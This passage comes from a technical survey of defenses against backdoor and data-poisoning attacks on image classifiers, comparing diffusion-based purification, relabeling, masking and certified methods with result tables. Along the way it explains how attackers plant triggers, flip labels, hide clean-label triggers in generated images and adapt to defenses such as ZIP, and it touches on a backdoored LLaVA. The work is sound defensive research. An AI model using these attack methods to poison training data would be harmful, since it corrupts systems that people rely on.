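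Better features helped most where VIBE had been weakest. On CIFAR-10, the full version's ASR fell from 9.0% to 0.9% against Adap-Blend and from 6.0% to 0.1% against LC. CLIP resists the attacks because it never trains on the poisoned labels, but it is far less accurate than VIBE on the two larger sets of classes. VIBE can use the given labels, most of which are correct.

Several attacks hardly work on frozen features even without a defense, so VIBE's near-zero ASRs against them are not evidence that it works. On CIFAR-10, undefended logistic regression had an ASR of only 0.2% under both LC and Adap-Patch. On ImageNet-1k, it had 0.1% under both variants of a universal backdoor attack, which is designed to target many classes at once. CIFAR-100 is the more serious test, since the undefended classifier had ASRs between 46% and 67% there, and both versions of VIBE kept every attack at or below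 2.1%.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* separately measures how much frozen features help against FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. FLIP chooses the new labels so that training on them imitates training on images with a trigger. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. In another test, the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats. The study compared each image's label with its neighbors' labels and measured how often a wrongly labeled image looked more suspicious than a correctly labeled one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.546 with features learned from the attacker's labels, 0.967 with DINOv2 features and 0.995 with the clean-label control.

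VIBE's classifier is closer to another test in that study, which compares each image with the average features of every class. On DINOv2 features, deleting the images that failed this test removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, with a loss of 6% of the data. For three harder pairs of similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived. This test was also the first to fail when the attacker knew the defense and could choose which images to relabel. Such an attacker would pick dogs whose DINOv2 features already resemble those of cats, so that neither the image nor the label gives a strong reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues' CLIP-based defense reduced the success rate of a FLIP attack from 99.2% to 0.5%, but the attacker did not adapt to the defense. Sabolić and colleagues did not test VIBE against attacks that change only labels.

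## Regenerating the training images

GSSD and VIBE leave the trigger in the training images and correct the labels. A defender can instead keep the labels and use a generative model to remove the square from the images while preserving the frog, then train an ordinary classifier on the result. Most of these defenses use a diffusion model. They add enough random noise to an image to hide the trigger, then use the model to remove the noise (a later section gives the equations). A model that has never seen the trigger is unlikely to put it back.

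### Wrong labels on clean images

After a poisoned-label attack, the labels are still wrong even if regeneration removes every trigger. In the CIFAR-10 example, the 5,000 poisoned images no longer have squares but are still labeled "airplane". About 556 of them are frogs, or 11% of all the frogs. Nothing in the pixels distinguishes these frogs from the others, so the network has no shortcut to learn. A classifier that reproduced the label frequencies would give a frog an 89% probability of being a frog, so its top answer would be right. But a large network can memorize the wrong labels, and it may then misclassify other frogs, with or without a square.

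In *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023) used Versatile Diffusion, a public model that can generate a new image with content similar to a given one. They made one variation of each training image without giving the model its class, matched the colors to the original's and kept the label. The defender needs a trustworthy public model but no clean images. They tested the method on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with 10% of the images poisoned, and on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 1% poisoned.

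Training on variations of unpoisoned ImageNette lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 74.6%, since a variation doesn't always show what the original showed. When the originals included images with a black, white or checkered patch and a false label, accuracy fell by another 7 to 9 points, presumably because of those labels. On the 100 classes, the variations lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but the false labels lowered it by less than 2, as one would expect at a 1% poisoning rate.

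To recover the accuracy, Struppek and colleagues added a teacher network trained normally on the original, poisoned images. The final classifier, the student, trains on the variations, with equal weight on the given labels and the teacher's predictions. The teacher has the backdoor, but it should classify the variation of a stamped frog as a frog if the variation contains no square.

| Data | Trigger | No defense, ACC / ASR (%) | Variations only, ACC / ASR (%) | Variations and teacher, ACC / ASR (%) |
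|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | Checkered patch | 80.3 / 99.9 | 66.3 / 10.6 | 79.1 / 1.1 |
| ImageNette | Yellow patch | 81.5 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 96.8 | 80.1 / 1.4 |
| ImageNette | Blue patch | 82.1 / 99.9 | 71.6 / 98.6 | 80.1 / 97.5 |
| ImageNette | Hello Kitty overlay | 80.8 / 85.4 | 70.5 / 4.1 | 79.5 / 18.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | White patch | 75.3 / 95.9 | 52.5 / 62.9 | 72.3 / 0.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Hello Kitty overlay | 74.5 / 80.0 | 53.5 / 1.9 | 72.2 / 84.3 |

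The teacher restores most of the accuracy, but its effect on the backdoor varies. With the Hello Kitty overlay on 100 classes, adding the teacher raised the ASR from 1.9% to 84.3%, more than with no defense. Struppek and colleagues observed that variations of these images often contain pink areas or flowers. These traces were probably enough to activate the teacher's backdoor, which the teacher then passed on to the student. With the yellow patch, adding the teacher had the opposite effect. Training on the variations alone gave an ASR of 96.8%, so traces of the patch must have survived in them, but the teacher apparently no longer reacted to these traces and so supplied the right classes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether adding the teacher will raise or lower the ASR.

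### Relabeling images as the trigger disappears

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, use a backdoored classifier to find the poisoned images and to suggest their true labels:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data.
2. Put each image through five rounds of adding and removing noise, and save ten partly cleaned versions from the end of each round.
3. Classify all fifty versions. The predictions for an ordinary frog should hardly change, while those for a stamped frog should switch from "airplane" to "frog" once the square has disappeared.
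4. Look for a label whose suspicious images are unusually numerous and switch to many different classes. This is the target class, and only suspicious images with that label need replacing.

If the square disappears in the first round, all fifty predictions may be "frog", and DataElixir adopts that as the new label. If the square lasts through two rounds, the predictions might be 20 for "airplane" and 30 for "frog". DataElixir treats an image as uncertain when the second most common prediction occurs at least five times. For uncertain images, it trains a new classifier on the data cleaned so far and accepts a label if this classifier agrees with the majority of the fifty predictions. It then fine-tunes the classifier on the enlarged set and uses it to label the rest. When DataElixir replaces an image, it uses one of that image's cleaned versions, chosen to differ clearly from the original.

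Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.4% to 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%. Across seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.6% to 0.8%, and accuracy rose from 64.8% to 65.7%. In the cleaned CIFAR-10 sets, an average of 98.1% of the labels were correct, so about 950 images had a wrong label, compared with 5,000 in the running example.

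Zhou and colleagues report detecting 92.8% of the images poisoned by LC, the clean-label attack, where an image counts as detected if its label changes. Because LC's poisoned images already had correct labels, each detection means that DataElixir replaced a correct label with a wrong one. This still broke the link between the trigger and the target class, and the ASR fell from 99.0% to 1.9%.

The main CIFAR-10 experiment also helped the defender a great deal, because the diffusion model had been trained on clean CIFAR-10, which presumably included the unaltered originals of the poisoned images. The tests with other generators are therefore more convincing. Against five attacks, a generator trained on ImageNet kept every ASR below 1%, with accuracy between 92.5% and 93.1%. One trained only on celebrity faces, which are not a CIFAR-10 class, kept the ASR at or below 1.4% and lowered accuracy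 by about two to four points.

### Purifying images whose labels are correct

After a clean-label attack, the defender should keep the labels and only has to remove the attacker's disturbance. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, do this with an *energy-based model*, which assigns a low number, the energy, to images that resemble its training data and a high one to images that do not. Starting from a training image $x_0$, the defender repeats a small step:

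$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \epsilon z_k$$

The gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction where the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the image slightly more typical. The term $z_k$ is fresh random noise, which disrupts the attacker's finely tuned pattern, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, has to stop before the image turns into a different one. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends the procedure to diffusion models, used alone or with an energy-based model.

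Diffusion methods are slow because they repeat many steps for every training image. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) instead uses a network that encodes an image as entries from a finite codebook and redraws it in one pass. The codebook has no entries for most faint disturbances, so the redrawn image loses them. The paper reports attack success rates between 0% and 1.64% and accuracy between 91% and 95%, at 50 times the speed of diffusion methods.

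### What the diffusion certificate guarantees

These results come from tests against known attacks, and a new attack might do better. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) offers a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, against any attack up to a certain size. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every training image, removes it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and trains a classifier. The defender repeats this with fresh noise, for example a thousand times, and classifies a test image by majority vote among the classifiers.

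Suppose the votes show, with high statistical confidence, that at least a share $p$ of all classifiers trained this way would choose the winning class, where $p$ is more than one half. The result of the vote then stays the same for every training set within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the one the defender has. Hong and colleagues measure the distance by adding up the Euclidean sizes of the changes to all the images. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

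The certificate covers very little tampering. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16 of the 255 brightness steps is a change of $\sqrt{3072} \times 16/255$, or 3.48. The attacks that Hong and colleagues tested could do this to 500 images, for a total of about 1,740. The certificate therefore does not cover these attacks at full strength, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge an extremely large gap between what they can certify and what these attacks can achieve.

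The proof also covers only *targeted poisoning*, in which the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify one particular, unaltered test image. It does not allow for a trigger in the test image or for relabeling. It guarantees only that tampering would not change the vote, which could be wrong even without tampering.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks to calculate certificates, at 15 seconds each. The networks' accuracy ranged from 92% down to 58% as the noise increased. In the tests against actual attacks, they used far fewer networks, so those results have no certificate but are easier for a defender to reproduce:

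| Training | Attack | No denoising, ACC / ASR (%) | σ = 0.1, ACC / ASR (%) | σ = 0.25, ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Bullseye Polytope (targeted) | 93.5 / 100 | 93.3 / 0 | 92.7 / 0 |
| From scratch | Witches' Brew (targeted) | 92.3 / 65.0 | 86.5 / 9.0 | 71.9 / 3.0 |
| From scratch | Sleeper Agent (backdoor), limit per pixel | 92.4 / 35.0 | 86.1 / 17.0 | 73.0 / 8.0 |
| From scratch | Sleeper Agent (backdoor), limit per image | 92.4 / 40.5 | 84.4 / 66.5 | 71.8 / 19.5 |

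The abstract calls the loss of accuracy negligible, which is true for fine-tuning a pre-trained network but not for training from scratch. Light denoising made the backdoor stronger in one version of Sleeper Agent. The tests also included LC, but it succeeded only 1% of the time without a defense, so the results don't show whether the defense works against it.

### When the generator learns the trigger

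A defender without a trustworthy generator might train one on the suspect images. Zhou and colleagues tried this by training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 data poisoned by BadNets. DataElixir still relabeled 85% of the stamped images, but the remaining 15%, about 730 images, were far more than enough for BadNets to work, and the ASR was 99.8%. The same generator kept the ASR at or below 1.5% against four attacks with other triggers. Bhat and colleagues, however, report that their purification still works when the generator's training data include poisoned images. The results may differ because of the attacks, since a generator can learn a patch that is identical in thousands of images more easily than a faint disturbance.

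Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, examined what such a generator draws. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public model that draws pictures from text, on ImageNette with "garbage truck" as the target class. They stamped a small black-and-white square on a tenth of the images from the other classes and changed the captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". Then they had the model draw 1,000 garbage trucks:

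| Generated image | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Something else, with the square | 54.0 |
| Garbage truck, with the square | 19.4 |
| Garbage truck, without the square | 26.1 |
| Something else, without the square | 0.5 |

The trigger square appeared in 73.4% of these images, compared with about 47% of the training images with that caption (assuming equal class sizes, which gives 0.9 stamped images for each genuine one). The model also generated garbage trucks with the square, although no genuine garbage truck in the training data had one.

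At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the generated images with the trigger did show garbage trucks. Such images do much less to create a backdoor, because the truck itself is enough to predict the label. Pan and colleagues therefore trained classifiers entirely on images from the poisoned generator, labeled with the class in the prompt:

| Data | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Original images, ACC / ASR (%) | Generated images, ACC / ASR (%) |
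|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | Patch | 1% | 99.4 / 87.1 | 96.9 / 0.7 |
| ImageNette | Patch | 5% | 99.4 / 99.4 | 94.4 / 55.6 |
| ImageNette | WaNet | 5% | 98.8 / 99.8 | 91.9 / 3.4 |
| Caltech15 | Patch | 1% | 99.8 / 95.5 | 90.7 / 1.3 |
| Caltech15 | Hello Kitty overlay | 1% | 99.8 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 47.7 |
| Caltech15 | WaNet | 1% | 99.8 / 90.0 | 90.8 / 29.6 |

The highlighted attack success rates of below 2% at a poisoning rate of 1% hold for only one of the three triggers on Caltech15, a set of 15 classes with 200 images each. The defense is therefore unreliable even when the attacker alters few images.

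The amplified trigger is more useful for detection. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors, including STRIP, on the training images and then on generated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.25. For the Hello Kitty overlay on ImageNette at a 5% poisoning rate, STRIP's score rose from 0.87 to 0.99. A defender can learn from this that someone has poisoned the data, and perhaps what the trigger looks like, but still has to find the poisoned training images.

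### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class can also classify images. The defender adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it once for each class name, and picks the class with the smallest error. Pan and colleagues tested such a *diffusion classifier* on CIFAR-10 after training the model on data poisoned with the patch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its ASR was 62.4%, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and its accuracy was slightly higher. At 10%, its ASR was 98.6%, which nearly eliminated its advantage.

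Discarding the largest 10% of the error values removes much of the square's influence on the comparison. When the model denoises a stamped frog as a "frog", it makes large errors around the square, because few of the frog images it was trained on had one. When it denoises the same image as an "airplane", it predicts the square better but the rest of the image worse. Discarding the largest errors lowered the ASR to 13.6% at a 1% poisoning rate and to 45.7% at 10%, with accuracies of 92.3% and 90.9%.

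### Triggers planted in generated images

People also use image generators to enlarge small training sets, which gives attackers another opportunity. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls this step can carry out a clean-label attack by hiding a trigger in the generated images. Existing clean-label attacks had mostly failed on generated images, and the best averaged an ASR of 18% over six small datasets. The new attack averaged 72% when it altered a fifth of the images in the target class, and accuracy hardly changed. Twenty people asked to pick the one altered image out of five did no better than guessing.

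DataElixir offered little protection. On a subset of CIFAR-10 with 100 original images per class, it lowered the ASR only from 98.3% to 78.3%, and on similar subsets of ImageNet and a face collection, the ASR stayed above 50%. One possible reason is that the labels are correct, so removing the trigger may not cause the change in prediction that DataElixir is designed to detect. Another is that a diffusion model may process a trigger created inside a different diffusion model as ordinary image content and restore it with the rest of the picture. Struppek and colleagues had expected their own diffusion-based defense to work better on less visible triggers, but they tested only visible ones. This attack suggests that a trigger can be invisible to people and still survive regeneration.

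## Cleaning each image before the classifier sees it

A defender who has only a finished classifier can still purify each new image before classifying it, even if the classifier runs on someone else's server and returns only a class name. Purification leaves the backdoor in the network, so the defender must purify every image for as long as the classifier is in use, although most images never had a trigger.

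A low ASR alone doesn't show that a purifier works, because turning every image solid gray would also produce a low ASR. Researchers therefore also report *poisoned accuracy* (PA), the share of triggered test images that the classifier puts in their true class. A good purifier brings PA close to ACC.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion models, which most recent purifiers use, have a forward process that adds noise and a reverse process that removes it. The forward process turns an image $x_0$ into a noisy version after $t$ steps:

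$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. Step $i$ adds noise with a small variance $\beta_i$. We write $\alpha_i$ for $1-\beta_i$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. As noise is added, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, usually in 1,000 steps, so the last image is almost pure noise.

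For the reverse process, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. One step back is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes all 1,000 steps. To purify a picture, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise and goes back from there.

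The main decision is how much noise to add. In *SampDetox* (2024), Yang, Jia and colleagues varied the amount on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five attacks with faint triggers. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, calculated from their noise schedule.

| Steps | Noise (brightness levels) | ACC (%) | PA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
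| 5 | 2 | 92.1 | 62.5 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 7 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 9 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 1.7 |

Up to 20 steps, more noise removes more triggers. Beyond that the ASR stays where it is and the classifier only loses accuracy. (The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Yang and colleagues' separate results for the same five attacks at 20 steps average an ASR of 3.6%.)

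A patch is harder to remove. If a square differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range, the difference is about 24 times the noise at 20 steps and five times the noise at 120. By contrast, a cartoon overlay at a mixing ratio of 0.1 changes no pixel by more than 25 levels. Yang and colleagues prove that noise always brings the triggered image closer to the clean one, but the theorem doesn't quantify the remaining difference, and a strong patch remains easy to see at usable noise levels. Whether the patch disappears depends on the denoising network, which may remove it as noise or keep it as part of the picture.

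In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023), Shi, Du and colleagues tested plain noising and denoising on ImageNette using DiffPure, a tool built to remove faint disturbances that fool ordinary classifiers. DiffPure reduced the attack success rate of a faint overlay from 99.9% to 43.8%, but that of a patch only from 94.5% to 91.4%. It also reduced accuracy by about six points.

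### Cutting out the region that decides the prediction

One way to avoid the trade-off is to find the trigger first and change only that part of the image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) did this for triggers that could plausibly appear in a scene, such as stickers. The defender needs the network's weights, clean unlabeled images of the same kind, and a labeled test set. The attacker may control all of training.

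1. Classify the image and compute a heatmap of the regions that pushed the network toward its prediction. The tool for this, GradCAM, takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to it, and adds them up, keeping only positive values.
2. Scale the heatmap from 0 to 1 and cover everything above a threshold with a gray box.
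3. Fill the box with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones.

The backdoored network relies so heavily on the sticker that, on a stamped stop sign, the sticker is the hottest region of the heatmap. On a clean sign, the hottest region is part of the sign itself, so the generator has to restore it after it is removed. Without this step, accuracy fell by as much as ten points. Doan and colleagues trained the generator to fill random boxes in unlabeled images, using one discriminator for the whole image and another for the filled region. They then set the removal threshold to remove as much as possible while keeping the accuracy loss on the test set under two points.

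The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note, a facial tattoo and a flag on a T-shirt. The attack success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.25% on CIFAR-10, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces, while accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Cleaning each image took 6 to 30 milliseconds on an RTX 2080 graphics card, far less than the diffusion methods need.

Larger triggers leave the generator more of the image to fill in. When a Post-it covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the ASR was only 1.9%, but PA dropped to 80.6%. A backdoor that reacted to the trigger only on certain people's faces kept an ASR of 15.2%. Doan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the network to keep its heatmap away from the trigger. This weakened the backdoor and reduced the network's accuracy. The network's confidence in its predictions also fell below 20%, which a defender could notice.

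In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) retested Februus with two newer versions of GradCAM, choosing the best threshold for each attack. On traffic signs, where their triggers were squares of one to nine pixels, the ASR stayed at 14.6% with one version and 38.0% with the other. On faces, ACC fell from 95.5% to about 65%. On CIFAR-10, Februus worked better on a shallow network like the one Doan and colleagues had used than on a ResNet-18. A defender therefore has to check that the heatmap works on the network being defended.

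### Finding the trigger by hiding patches

Sun and colleagues' own method, BDMAE, also locates the trigger and repaints it, but needs only the classifier's predictions. It uses a *masked autoencoder*, a self-supervised network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The public version they used, trained on ImageNet, divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and can restore the main content when 75% of the patches are hidden.

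1. Hide a random 75% of the patches, let the autoencoder fill them in, and ask the classifier for a class. Repeat this 25 times.
2. Give each patch two scores. The image score is high where the restored picture differs from the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw a square that it cannot see. The label score is the share of the 25 trials in which the patch was hidden and the prediction changed.
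3. Refine each score in ten rounds. Hide half of the most suspicious patches, preferring neighbors, and query the classifier again. If the prediction changes, raise the scores of the hidden patches and lower those of the other suspicious ones. If it doesn't, do the opposite.
4. Average the two scores, hide the patches above a threshold (at most a quarter of the image), fill them in and classify the result.

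The third step is necessary because clean patches can, by chance, score as high as the patch containing the square. Suppose the square fits inside one patch, and the prediction changes exactly when that patch is hidden. That patch's label score is then about 0.75. A clean patch's score rises whenever both it and the square are hidden, which happens in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of trials. With only 25 trials, chance moves a score by about 0.1, so among 196 patches, some clean ones will score as high as the square's.

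Larger triggers weaken the label score further. If a square trigger overlaps four patches and any visible piece of it can still activate the backdoor, a random mask blocks the trigger in only 32% of trials. The image score works better for larger triggers and worse for tiny ones, so BDMAE needs both scores.

On CIFAR-10, with square triggers of up to 3×3 pixels, ACC fell from 93.3% to 92.7% and PA was 91.1%. In a smaller test on 500 images, ASR fell from 99.0% to 0.7%, compared with about 16% for DiffPure. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, ACC fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, although Sun and colleagues state in their introduction that the method does not compromise clean images. PA was higher, at 73.9%, probably because BDMAE hides the trigger in a triggered image but hides the patches the prediction depends on most in a clean one.

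Triggers made of irregular curves that differ from image to image were harder to remove, and their attack success rate remained at 10% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 27% on traffic signs. BDMAE is not meant for triggers that cover the whole image. The "Blended" attack in Sun and colleagues' tests is a patch of faint noise in one corner, so their success against it doesn't show whether BDMAE can remove cartoon overlays.

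The steps add up to about 47 queries per image, which matters if the classifier's owner charges for each one or limits their number.

### Blurring the image and redrawing the detail

Shi and colleagues' method, ZIP (zero-shot image purification), blurs the whole image without looking for the trigger, then uses a diffusion model to generate new detail that fits the blurred version. It requires only one query per image and works without clean data or knowledge of the attack.

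Let $Bx$ be the image $x$ with every block of pixels replaced by the block's average. Any image is then the sum of a coarse part, $Bx$, and a detail part, $x - Bx$. For a block with brightness values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the coarse part is 25 everywhere and the detail is −15, −5, 5 and 15. ZIP starts from pure noise and corrects the model's draft $x_t$ at every reverse step:

$$\hat{x}_t = B\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t\right) + (x_t - Bx_t)$$

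The bracketed term is the incoming image $x_{\text{in}}$ noised to the level of step $t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the network's noise estimate. The corrected draft therefore takes its coarse part from the incoming image and its detail from the model.

The average of the trigger survives this. Suppose the attacker stamps a 2×2 checkerboard of black and white pixels onto an even area with a brightness of 100. If the blur averages blocks of 2×2 pixels and one block coincides with the trigger, it leaves a smudge 27 levels brighter than the surroundings. With blocks of 4×4 pixels, the smudge is only 7 levels brighter. Shi and colleagues' own analysis likewise gives the purified image as the clean one plus a blurred trigger and a small error. To let the model remove the smudge, ZIP gradually reduces the correction:

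$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t^{\lambda})\,\hat{x}_t + \bar\alpha_t^{\lambda}\,x_t$$

Near the end, $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches 1, and the result comes mostly from the model's own draft. A larger $\lambda$ delays this shift. On CIFAR-10, ZIP also runs the same procedure with a grayscale version instead of the blurred one and averages the two corrected drafts.

| Data | Attack | ACC, no defense (%) | ACC, ZIP (%) | PA, ZIP (%) | ASR, ZIP (%) |
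|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 82.3 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 80.3 | 72.6 | 58.0 | 7.8 |
| German traffic signs | BadNets | 96.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 6.2 |
| German traffic signs | Blend | 96.6 | 95.7 | 81.3 | 8.5 |
| ImageNette | BadNets | 85.0 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNette | Blend | 86.1 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 8.4 |

The true success rates are probably lower than these. Without a defense, the BadNets classifier for traffic signs had an ASR of 100% and a PA of 5.7%. The two can add up to more than 100% only if the triggered test set includes real members of the target class. If the same images count toward the ASR, a perfect classifier would score 5.7% as well, and ZIP's 6.2% is nearly perfect. PA is the more informative column, and it shows that ZIP restores patched images much better than images with an overlay. (The overlay here was a random pattern at a mixing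 ratio of 0.2.)

Shi and colleagues also used different settings for different attacks, although ZIP is supposed to work without knowledge of the attack. On ImageNette, the main results use 2×2 blocks for BadNets and 4×4 blocks for the other attacks. This makes little difference, since 4×4 blocks gave BadNets an ASR of 7.2% and an ACC of 82.8%. But they also set $\lambda$ to 2 for Blend and 10 for patches, and they don't report results with the same value for both.

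ZIP is much weaker if the attacker knows about it. Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who purifies triggered images with ZIP, relabels them as the target class and adds them to the training set. The network then learned to react to whatever ZIP leaves behind. At test time, purification activated the backdoor, raising the original patch's ASR from 24.0% without a defense to 79.9% with ZIP. When the defender used the blur without the grayscale version, the ASR was 18.5%. For the overlay, the ASR was 21.8% without a defense, 75.2% with ZIP and 28.8% with the blur alone. Shi and colleagues recommend varying the transformation so that the attacker cannot predict it, but against the overlay, the changed version still had a higher ASR than no defense.

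### Adding more noise where the image changed

SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image and heavy noise to suspicious pixels. Yang and colleagues based it on an experiment with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, in which they measured how visible each trigger was and how much noise was needed to disable it. Faint triggers stopped working after a little noise. The triggers that survived more noise were all easy to see, which should make them easy to locate.

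1. Add 20 steps of noise to the whole image and remove it again. This should destroy faint triggers.
2. Compare the result with the original, pixel by pixel, using a standard measure of how similar two images look around each point.
3. Add up to 120 steps of noise to each pixel, in proportion to how much its surroundings changed, and remove it.

A pixel in the square with a dissimilarity of 0.8 gets 96 steps of noise, and a pixel of the frog with a dissimilarity of 0.05 gets only 6. During the last denoising, SampDetox leaves each pixel alone until the step count has come down to that pixel's own noise level. (The printed algorithm multiplies by similarity instead of dissimilarity, which would put the most noise on the clean parts. The accompanying explanation makes clear that this is a slip.)

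The second round of noise is essential for strong triggers. Against SIG's wave pattern, the ASR was 92.3% with the first round alone and 11.0% with both. The second round made almost no difference against faint triggers such as WaNet.

Across all ten attacks on CIFAR-10, SampDetox lowered the average ASR to 3.6%, while ACC fell from 90.9% to 88.6%. Yang and colleagues found similar ASRs on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. They also tested attackers who added noise during training to make the trigger more robust, and the ASR stayed at or below 5.2%. But those attackers did not train on purified images, the strategy that had made using ZIP help the attacker.

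### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues ran BDMAE and ZIP on the same attacked CIFAR-10 networks. Each cell gives ASR and PA.

| Trigger | Attack | BDMAE (%) | ZIP (%) | SampDetox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | BadNets | 2.3 / 90.1 | 7.2 / 86.5 | 2.1 / 90.2 |
| Overlay on the whole image | Blend | 96.5 / 14.9 | 8.7 / 63.8 | 2.0 / 86.7 |
| Wave pattern on the whole image | SIG | 96.7 / 10.1 | 36.6 / 35.6 | 11.0 / 65.1 |
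| Warp | WaNet | 50.6 / 23.2 | 8.4 / 85.2 | 5.6 / 88.9 |
| Hidden noise, different for each image | ISSBA | 22.4 / 53.1 | 1.8 / 85.5 | 1.6 / 86.5 |

BDMAE fails on overlay triggers, as expected, since no quarter of the image contains the whole trigger. Shi and colleagues got the same result, with an attack success rate of 99.9%. Februus is not in this comparison, but it also removes one region, so it would presumably fail the same way.

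The results for patches are less certain than they look. *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a competing purifier, reports new tests of ZIP and SampDetox on CIFAR-10. The table compares the success rates from these tests with those Yang and colleagues reported.

| Attack | ZIP, Yang and colleagues (%) | ZIP, *Lite-BD* (%) | SampDetox, Yang and colleagues (%) | SampDetox, *Lite-BD* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
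| BadNets | 7.2 | 100 | 2.1 | 98.8 |
| Blend | 8.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| WaNet | 8.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| SIG | 36.6 | 92.0 | 11.0 | 30.7 |

The two sets of tests roughly agree on the faint overlay and the warp but disagree completely on the patch. In Yang and colleagues' test, light noise alone lowered the ASR of BadNets to 6.6%, while DiffPure barely affected the patch on ImageNette. Both sets of tests come from researchers promoting their own methods. Differences in the patch's contrast or position, or in the diffusion model, could explain the disagreement, since moderate noise fails to hide a high-contrast patch.

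Two other papers also found weaknesses in ZIP. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way, and instead removes different kinds of trigger in successive stages. *BadToken* (2025) applied ZIP to images for a backdoored version of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. Purification helped somewhat, but triggers, especially patches, often reappeared in the redrawn images. BDMAE therefore has the more consistent record against patches on small images, and it depends less on how a diffusion model treats the trigger.

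The methods also differ in what they require and how long they take:

| Method | Access to the classifier | Generative model | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | Weights and gradients | GAN trained on clean images of the same kind | 0.006–0.03 s |
| BDMAE | About 47 queries | Public masked autoencoder | 0.2–0.5 s |
| ZIP | One query | Public diffusion model | 0.35–2.3 s; 0.07 s in batches of 64 |
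| SampDetox | One query | Diffusion model trained on similar images | 0.5 s; 0.07 s with a faster sampler |

The times come from different graphics cards, and all except those for Februus include classification. ZIP's times are for a faster sampler, which takes larger reverse steps. Without that sampler, Yang and colleagues measured nearly 14 seconds per image. Shi and colleagues reached 0.07 seconds by tiling 64 small images into one large picture and purifying them together, which doesn't help when images arrive one at a time.

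### When the trigger is an ordinary object

Shi and colleagues argue that ZIP works because a diffusion model has learned from pictures of faces, cars and buildings, but not from the attacker's artificial patterns, so it should restore the objects and remove the patterns. Yang and colleagues' proof that SampDetox can locate a trigger depends on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a random colored square, but not for the purple sunglasses in Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition. A model trained on faces has learned from many pictures of people in sunglasses, so it will redraw them.

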